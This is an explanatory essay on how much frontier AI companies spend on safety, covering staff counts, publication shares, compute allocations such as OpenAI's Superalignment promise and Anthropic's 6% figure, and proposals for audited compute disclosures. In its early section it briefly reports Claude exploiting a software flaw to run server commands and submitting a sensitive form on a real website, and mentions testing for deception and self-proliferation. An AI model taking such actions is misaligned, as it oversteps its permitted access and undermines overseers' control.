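# How much frontier AI companies spend on safety, and how many people work on it

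## What counts as safety work at an AI company

AI safety work is the research, testing and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, accidents or behavior their makers did not intend. A good part of it happens inside frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies publish papers, test results and incident reports about safety, but not a safety budget. Anyone who wants to know how much they spend on safety, or how many people they employ to work on it, has to make an estimate, and its size depends heavily on what is counted as safety work.

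Questions about safety spending and staffing usually concern four frontier AI companies, all of which say they invest in safety. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its models in a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The last two labs are part of much larger companies, whose corporate totals also cover a search engine or social networks. For this reason, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts only the AI labs within Google and Meta.

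People ask about safety resources partly because companies publicly cite safety as a reason to build powerful AI. In 2023 Anthropic said a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. The same year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) quotes both statements and tests whether safety research depends on frontier models, using 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored each one's central result for this dependence. Of the 477 with enough evidence for a score, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 157 benefited from stronger models, but their central results also held on weaker ones. Among the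 most-cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model. At least for published work, access to the best models is useful but seldom necessary.

Critics doubt that companies' safety efforts match their rhetoric. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued in *Time* in 2023 that progress in capabilities was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Checking whether a company meets that target requires deciding which work counts, and including "ethical use" makes the category broader than safety alone.

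### From alignment research to content moderation

The narrowest definition of safety work covers only research on the models themselves. Alignment researchers try to make an AI system act as its developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to understand how it works internally. One clear example is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a 2024 method for getting its o1 model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Another is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes things Claude did that nobody wanted. In one group of cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

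In dangerous-capability testing, researchers measure whether a model could do serious damage or help someone else do it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 1.0 models could persuade and deceive, carry out cyber-attacks, spread and sustain themselves without human help, and reason about themselves. Anthropic sets thresholds for such capabilities, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* records changes to two of them, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing together make up safety research, which is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not.

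Safeguards protect a product in use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs on Claude. After each response, a short added instruction prompts the model to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A system like this runs on customer traffic, so its total cost grows with the number of users. A company's spending on safeguards could therefore double because its sales doubled, without the company learning anything more about alignment.

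Security and policy work are less closely connected to AI safety than safeguards are. Security staff protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), among other things. Anthropic lists weight security among its measures against harm from misaligned models, but a company would protect such a valuable asset even if it thought its models were harmless. Policy staff deal with governments, sometimes about safety. For example, some of Claude's unintended actions involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Other policy work is ordinary lobbying, and outsiders can't easily tell how much.

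Content moderation, the removal and reporting of harmful material that users post, is the broadest category. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation that quarter. This is safety work in the everyday sense, but it would exist even if Meta had never trained a language model.

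### Forty thousand people at Meta

Meta's public figures for "safety and security" show how much a broad definition can increase a reported total. In September 2021 the company, then called Facebook, announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (Reuters, 2021) reported that 40,000 people worked on these issues, up from 10,000 five years earlier. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) called the 40,000 "employees". The difference in wording matters because outside contractors did much of Facebook's content review.

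Meta's later spending totals are larger. On a web page that was online in April 2024, Meta gave the same headcount, around 40,000, and a total of more than $20 billion since 2016. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada told Canadian parliamentarians that the company had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024).

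These figures are hard to reconcile. The increase from $13 billion to $20 billion works out to a little under $3 billion a year if the web page was current, close to the earlier pace. A further $30 billion in six months, with no change in headcount, can hardly be explained by spending alone. The page may have been years out of date, or the witness may have used a wider definition or misspoken.

The dispute over the total hardly matters for AI safety, because the work Meta describes beside its figure is blocking fake accounts, protecting politicians' profiles and removing more than 200 networks of accounts built to manipulate public debate. None of this bears on whether an AI model does what its developers intend. Some of the 40,000 people may do alignment research, but the figure doesn't show how many. Meta does produce AI safeguards, such as Llama Guard 2, a tool that outside developers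 can use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Meta's *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* includes it alongside the company's renewable-energy purchases and its accounts for teenagers.

### Work that serves two purposes

Content moderation is fairly easy to exclude from a count of safety work. Some work at the centre of the field is harder to classify because it makes a model both safer and more useful. A company can record this work in its accounts as either safety or product development.

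The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these comparisons to predict which answers people will like. Training then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Its answers were more truthful and less toxic. They were also so much more useful that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

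The researchers on that project were trying to make a model do what people wanted, which is close to the definition of alignment, but they also produced something that customers would much rather buy. Counting the whole project as safety would put a large piece of product development in the safety budget, while counting it all as capabilities research, meaning work meant to make models more able, would leave out a real contribution to alignment. One could ask how much of the work the company would have done anyway for commercial reasons, and count only the rest. That seems like the right question to ask about claims of safety spending, but an outsider has almost no way to answer it.

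The problem also affects proposals to set aside resources for safety in advance. Gan simulated how a company might divide its computing power and found that committing to a fixed rule has little downside, even before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Drawing the line in practice

The most careful recent attempts to separate safety work from other work come from people who want to slow AI development. On 10 November 2026, Eli Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute (the computing power they use to train, test and run models) and that outside auditors check the reports. Any such scheme needs a rule for classifying uses of compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed one a week later in *How should we define "capabilities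 activities" for the purpose of pacing?*

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that would let a law or a voluntary commitment restrict the compute companies use to improve AI. It has to meet three conditions. Cutting "capabilities activities" must slow AI progress substantially; this must remain true when companies relabel their work to escape the limit; and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity. Westover and Sheffield point out that a very crude definition, which counts everything an AI company does as "capabilities", would meet all three. They prefer a finer one because it leaves companies compute for improving safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore count "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" as non-capabilities.

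The word "narrow" is important because Westover and Sheffield would rather class harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI be classed as something else. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track whether an activity really improves capabilities. If their version proves too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both of the narrow categories, in which case safety research itself could count as capabilities.

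That preference makes sense for a speed limit, because a company that wants to avoid the limit has every reason to describe its work as safety. As a measure of safety effort, it produces an undercount, because it excludes all the doubtful cases. The safety total can't be taken from what remains either, because that also includes product development.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the same day, take a similar line. They count as capabilities any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, including work that also benefits safety, so human-feedback training of the InstructGPT kind would fall entirely on that side. They too admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their made-up example of a company's disclosure is useful here:

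| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% |

Without changing how it uses its compute, this imaginary company could report that 4% goes to safety if it counts only research, or 8% if it adds safeguards. It could report 20% if it also counts a generous share of the mixed-purpose work in the top row.

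### Four things to count

Whatever definition an estimator settles on, there are four quantities to apply it to: people, publications, compute and money.

Headcount measures how much skilled labour a company commits to safety, but not the resources those people have. Ten researchers with thousands of chips can run experiments that a hundred researchers without that computing power cannot. Because many employees divide their time between safety and other work, a careful count uses full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

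Counting publications captures work that outsiders can read and judge but misses work that a company keeps private. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* took items from three annual reviews of the field and found that frontier labs contributed to 36.3% of those with known affiliations and 52.0% of the highly cited ones. These shares depend on what the reviewers noticed. Daniel Tan (2026) suspects that labs have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets about how they train their models. This is a plausible guess, and if he is right, a publication count is most likely to miss mixed-purpose work.

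Compute measures the scale of experiments but undercounts work that needs few chips. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to slow AI down. Applying the same rule to safety would exclude most theory, which can advance with little compute. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all four companies, but it combines research, training and customer use. The breakdown has to come from the company, as it did when Anthropic released figures on its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

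Measuring safety work in money puts salaries, chips and grants into a single unit, but doesn't show what the spending achieved. Spending is also the measure outsiders have the least information about. Financial filings help little when a company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", as Anthropic does in a passage that Gan quotes. An outsider who wants a dollar figure has to estimate it from the other counts, starting with the number of people and what each costs.

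## Counting the people who work on safety

None of the four companies appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measurements for tracking AI development inside frontier labs: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. None of them is a headcount. The available figures come mostly from outsiders and former employees.

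### Tallies by outsiders

The most detailed public tally is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates his 2022 count. He listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work, meaning research on the systems themselves rather than on policy, and estimated that they have about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide, twice his 2022 figure. He put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30, OpenAI at 15, and Meta at 5, in a group he lists as "Meta superintelligence alignment and safety". Together the four companies have 90, or about 15% of the field. He put the UK government's AI Security Institute at 50, more than any of the four companies.

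A separate list covers non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy, and adds another 500 people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ten each. Anthropic and Meta have no entry, although both employ policy staff, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a company has nobody doing this work.

In reply to readers' questions, McAleese said he had looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess". When one reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, he answered that he had partly inferred them from the companies' research agendas and output, and had included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates could be too low because both companies had grown quickly. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at "40+".

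He also noted that his approach misses staff who work on safety some of the time, and there may be many of them. This omission matters more than the exact size of any team. Although he labels his figures FTEs, they are closer to a headcount of dedicated teams. If 100 engineers at Google DeepMind each spent one day a week on safety, a true FTE count for the company would rise from 30 to 50.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up since 2022, and suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. The reader estimated that if that pattern continued, the real 2025 total would be 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's figure. Applied evenly to the four companies, that correction would raise the count from 90 people to between 135 and 180. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but said the estimates had also gone up because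 he had changed his model. The old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded. The new model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, which McAleese conceded is probably too high.

He found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, which a reader contrasted with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year among capabilities researchers. But because he assumed that each organisation's size stayed constant, the 21% comes entirely from new organisations and doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic expanded its safety teams.

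Six months later, the journalist Parmy Olson produced a much larger number for the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, her Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), gave "a rough estimate" of staffing and concluded that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count did not include Meta.

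According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose how she counted safety staff or define a safety role. Her total could include people who work on alignment research, policy or enforcing rules for users. The summary also mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but does not make clear whether these figures are Olson's. If they are, her total leaves about 170 people for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, compared with McAleese's 70.

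The aeroplane comparison has spread further than the number it described. The title of Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) extends it to the whole field. Olson's 373 people would fill one large airliner, but McAleese's 600 technical researchers would need two, and adding his 500 policy and advocacy staff would require a third.

### What the companies and their staff have said

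Google DeepMind's researchers have said more about the growth of their safety teams than about their size. In August 2024, leaders of its AGI Safety and Alignment team published a summary of recent work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in under two years. The team's size can't be worked out from these percentages, which would fit growth from 20 people to 38 or from 50 to 95. They also leave out a separate group under the same manager that worked on safety training for the current Gemini models. Whether to count that group depends on how safety work is defined.

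Even Anthropic's alignment team is hard to count, because some of its work serves both safety and the product. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes people who study the risks of AI models and test whether Claude stays honest and harmless. The same team also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude, and an assistant's character is part of what customers pay for. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500 in March 2026. McAleese's figure of 40 would be less than 3% of that, a strikingly low share for a company that describes itself as a safety company, which is a reason to suspect that he left out many people.

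Meta's own figure of 40,000 is too broad to help here. The company broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into its generative AI group. McAleese's guess of 5 people is for a newer group, and little public information is available to check it.

### The history of OpenAI's safety teams

The history of OpenAI's safety staff is better documented than that of any other company's, because they have left, regrouped and changed managers so often and so publicly. The first large departure led to the founding of Anthropic, a competitor. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to the new company, according to Contrary Research. Not all of them worked on safety, but the group believed that making models bigger was not enough and that alignment needed separate work.

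In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That October OpenAI added a Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

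Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that growing distrust of OpenAI and Altman might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Such moves lower OpenAI's count and raise Anthropic's, but they don't change the total for the four companies.

The best-known estimate of the losses dates from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that spring, told *Fortune* that about half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He estimated that about 16 remained out of around 30. He thought the others had given up individually rather than left in a coordinated protest. He was estimating from memory more than two years ago, so his figures don't show how many such staff OpenAI has now.

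In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam. A month later, when Miles Brundage resigned, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. In November Lilian Weng, who ran a larger unit called Safety Systems, announced that she was leaving too. In her farewell message she said the unit had more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts.

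Mission Alignment lasted 16 months. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its seven employees within the company. Achiam became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. The same month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week. OpenAI still had a safety team in October 2026, when David Robinson, who had led its transparency work, resigned. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

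Dissolving a safety team does not necessarily reduce the number of people working on safety. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, the number of safety staff fell by seven only if all seven members had counted as safety staff before and none did afterwards. Achiam's new job involves studying AI's effects on society, which only a broad definition of safety work would include. A company can also have a good reason to break up a team. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence the training directly, while a separate team may not hear about a problem until the model is nearly finished.

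Even so, reorganising a team does harm that a headcount doesn't measure. A team has a leader who can ask for computing power and object when a manager wants to borrow its people for a product launch. Once the team is split across several departments, its former members have to make those objections alone, and they are much harder for an outsider to count. Kokotajlo's estimate is better evidence of a real loss than any of the reorganisations, because he was counting people who had left the company.

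Lists of departures are also biased, because the press reports when a researcher resigns with a public warning but not when a new one starts. A team could therefore be growing even if it appeared in the news only when it lost people. Weng's 80 people and the reported 200 at OpenAI in 2026 would suggest this kind of growth if they covered the same jobs, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Publications as a stand-in for staff time

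Research output offers another way to estimate how a company uses its researchers. If a third of a company's papers concern safety, perhaps about a third of its research time goes to safety. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* applied this idea to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 posts from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023.

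Finke gave the titles to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety items changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a "very robust" trend that Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. He concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

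Readers soon noticed that Finke's program had not searched a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts, which don't appear on its main site. The omission makes Anthropic's safety share too low in any year when the blog was active. It could also create a false decline. If Anthropic's researchers gradually moved their posts from the main site to the blog, the share on the main site would fall even if they were writing as much about safety as before. Finke accepted that he would need to produce a second version. Until someone adds the missing posts, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence that its priorities changed.

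A reader also pointed out that frontier labs seldom publish research that improves their best models, because it would help competitors. Finke supposed that successful results would at least come out after six months or so, but the reader said that they rarely do. The unpublished work is therefore mostly capabilities research, so for all three companies the safety share of publications will tend to overstate the safety share of the work. Google DeepMind's figure also has an error in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of natural science that has nothing to do with Gemini. These papers lower its safety share but aren't evidence of how it staffs its language models.

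Sorting by title adds some noise. For example, readers can't tell from the title of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper that the work was mixed-purpose. Finke thought the largest fault in his method was that it counted every item equally, even though a short blog post takes far less work than a paper that took twenty people a year. He suggested using research papers in place of blog posts and weighting them by number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to staff time.

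### How far the definition moves the count

The table below leaves out Finke's results because they are shares rather than headcounts. It also leaves out Google DeepMind's growth rates, which can't be converted to headcounts without a starting number.

| Company | Figure | Date | Source | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 | August 2024 | Kokotajlo | Staff focused on long-term AGI risks |
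| OpenAI | More than 80 | November 2024 | Weng | The whole Safety Systems unit, including policy experts |
| OpenAI | 15 | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Mentat, citing unnamed reports | Not defined |
| Anthropic | 40 (no company figure) | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
| Google DeepMind | 30, or "40+" according to a reader | 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams; the reader's "safety team" is not defined |
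| Meta | **No usable figure**; one guess of 5 | September 2025 | McAleese | Superintelligence alignment and safety group |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 | March 2026 | Olson, as reported by Mentat | Full-time safety staff, not defined further |

The two OpenAI figures from 2024 show most clearly how much the count depends on the definition. Kokotajlo counted people who worried about AGI. Three months later, Weng counted everyone in a unit that also kept current products safe, and got a figure five times as large. OpenAI almost certainly didn't hire more than 60 safety researchers in the weeks after Kokotajlo spoke. Intelligibberish gives roughly 4,500 employees for OpenAI in March 2026. McAleese's 15 people would be 0.3% of that total, and the reported 200 would be 4.4%.

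The same gap appears across companies. McAleese counts 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson's count for the same three companies is about 370, after subtracting the two or three people at xAI. Hiring in the six months between the counts may explain some of the difference, but safety teams would have had to quadruple in that time to explain all of it. Most of it probably comes from jobs that Olson included and McAleese did not, such as work on safeguards or policy. Without Olson's definition, nobody can say which jobs those were or what they would cost.

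## Measuring the share of computing power that goes to safety

Outsiders can't infer how many chips a company's safety researchers can use from how many researchers it employs, but two published figures give some indication. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one branch of safety research, and in September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of how much compute its safety work had used in one week.

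### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised that, over the following four years, it would devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the team's task, which was to work out how to align superintelligent AI.

It is hard to hold a company to this wording. The announcement didn't state how much compute OpenAI had secured, or whether undelivered chips it had ordered would count. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on a problem, not for one team in particular. It called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute as well. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, in *Fortune*) reports that the team never had a clear method for calculating the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it might mean 20% each year, 5%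 each year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute of 2023, and OpenAI has grown enormously since then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the company's total capacity in gigawatts, probably the peak power that its computing equipment draws. A fifth of the capacity at the end of 2023 comes to 0.04 gigawatts. If OpenAI had kept that much running for safety throughout, its share of the total would have shrunk quickly:

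| End of | OpenAI's capacity | 0.04 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW (estimated) | 2% |

If the promise meant 5% a year, each share would be a quarter as large. All these shares are approximate, because OpenAI made the promise in July rather than December and may have meant to include chips still on order.

Growth doesn't explain how little the team received, though. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. According to these sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Five sources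 said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Together, these accounts are good evidence that the team was short of computing power. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise could be read as letting the company provide most of the computing power near the end of the four years, and a share of 1–2% in the first year would fit that reading. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left.

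OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and emphasized testing models under development. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as a restatement of the 2023 promise, but that promise concerned only superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include safeguards that run on customer traffic. He told *The New Yorker* only that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

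### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

The total in this calculation excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller than the calculated share. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, for example, non-capabilities research gets 4% of all compute, but about 6% of research compute.

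Anthropic calls its estimate conservative. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives two reasons. Anthropic did not count mixed-purpose work as safety, and it left out the separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. Leaving out mixed-purpose work also causes an undercount in Westover and Sheffield's classification.

The safety share could change a great deal depending on how much mixed-purpose work is credited to safety. Suppose mixed-purpose work took 10% of Anthropic's research compute, a figure invented for illustration. Crediting half of it to safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%, and crediting all of it would raise the share to 16%. If mixed-purpose work took 40%, also an invented figure, crediting half would raise the share to 26%.

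Anthropic published a second figure, about 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 takes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes takes it as the share of all research compute that goes to this AI-driven research. Both readings are plausible. On EconoTimes's reading, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, and that work might need only 12% of the compute if much of it consists of writing code. On IT之家's reading, if AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, it would account for half of the safety total, and safety's share of the remaining research would be 4%. Under either reading, 12% is not Anthropic's overall safety share, and it isn't needed to estimate the company's safety spending.

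A single week can't show a trend. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months, so safety's share falls when a big training run starts and rises when it ends, even if the safety researchers' work doesn't change. Testing before a release could raise the share. The share also doesn't show growth in total compute. If Anthropic doubled its research compute and kept safety at 6%, its safety researchers would have twice as much compute. The company plans to publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so data for more weeks may follow. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if the leading companies agree to slow down.

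OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts but has not broken it down by purpose. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

### How much would be enough

A 6% share is very low compared with the targets some researchers have proposed. But the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024 is for budgets, so it can't be compared directly with a share of compute.

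The more recent *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit now to devoting at least 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd puts at $3–6 billion. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, so going from 169 to 205 is just over seven doublings. That would multiply the damage by almost 150, to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

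The author, ptd, admits that the doubling rule is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The nuclear comparison is weak too, because the safety share of a reactor's cost pays for protective equipment, which is closer to safeguards and security than to alignment research. But ptd calls 25% "obviously, not enough" and defends it as a demand that companies might accept and that would set a precedent.

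The usual objection to any such minimum is that much safety research needs little compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic says of its own 6% share that safety research seldom uses as much compute as training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the whole effort. The finding that only 2.7% of safety papers needed a frontier model supports this view. However, researchers choose projects they can get the chips for, so published papers would look much the same if safety teams had been short of compute.

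However, one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. A low share could therefore mean that safety researchers need few chips, or that managers reject their requests for more. Companies could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing how much compute their safety teams ask for and how much they get.

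The disagreement can be put in mathematical terms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If safety research followed the same equation, doubling its compute with no new staff would raise its output by 37%, and doubling its staff with no new compute would raise it by 46%. Some people think safety research needs few chips, which would imply a smaller exponent on compute. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the compute would raise output by only 15%.

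Gan's simulations compare taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research, assuming that extra safety compute produces knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. In a scenario where developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. The best of the rules that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. Gan also finds that which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid development is over. Above a certain gain, taking compute from customers alone loses less, because cutting capabilities research would delay that gain. Since the model assumes that more compute helps safety research, these results can't show whether compute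 is what safety research lacks.

A company can also raise safety's share by doing less capabilities research. Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capabilities compute and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They illustrate the idea with a second invented disclosure, in which capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, and non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Non-capabilities research rises from 6% to 37% of research compute, which would pass a one-third target, although the compute it uses less than triples.

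### Checking a company's figures

Any minimum or cap needs numbers that outsiders can trust. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A company's total compute is easier to verify than how the company divides it. Outsiders can count chips and power stations, but a chip running an alignment experiment looks the same as one running any other experiment.

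Dean and Larsen's plan for audited disclosures tries to solve this problem in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). The entry for a research job records who owns it, when it ran, what code and data it used, and which AI agents started it. The entry for customer use records whether the results feed back into training.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities. The company converts its different chips into a common unit and estimates how many stood idle.
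3. The company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes around 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

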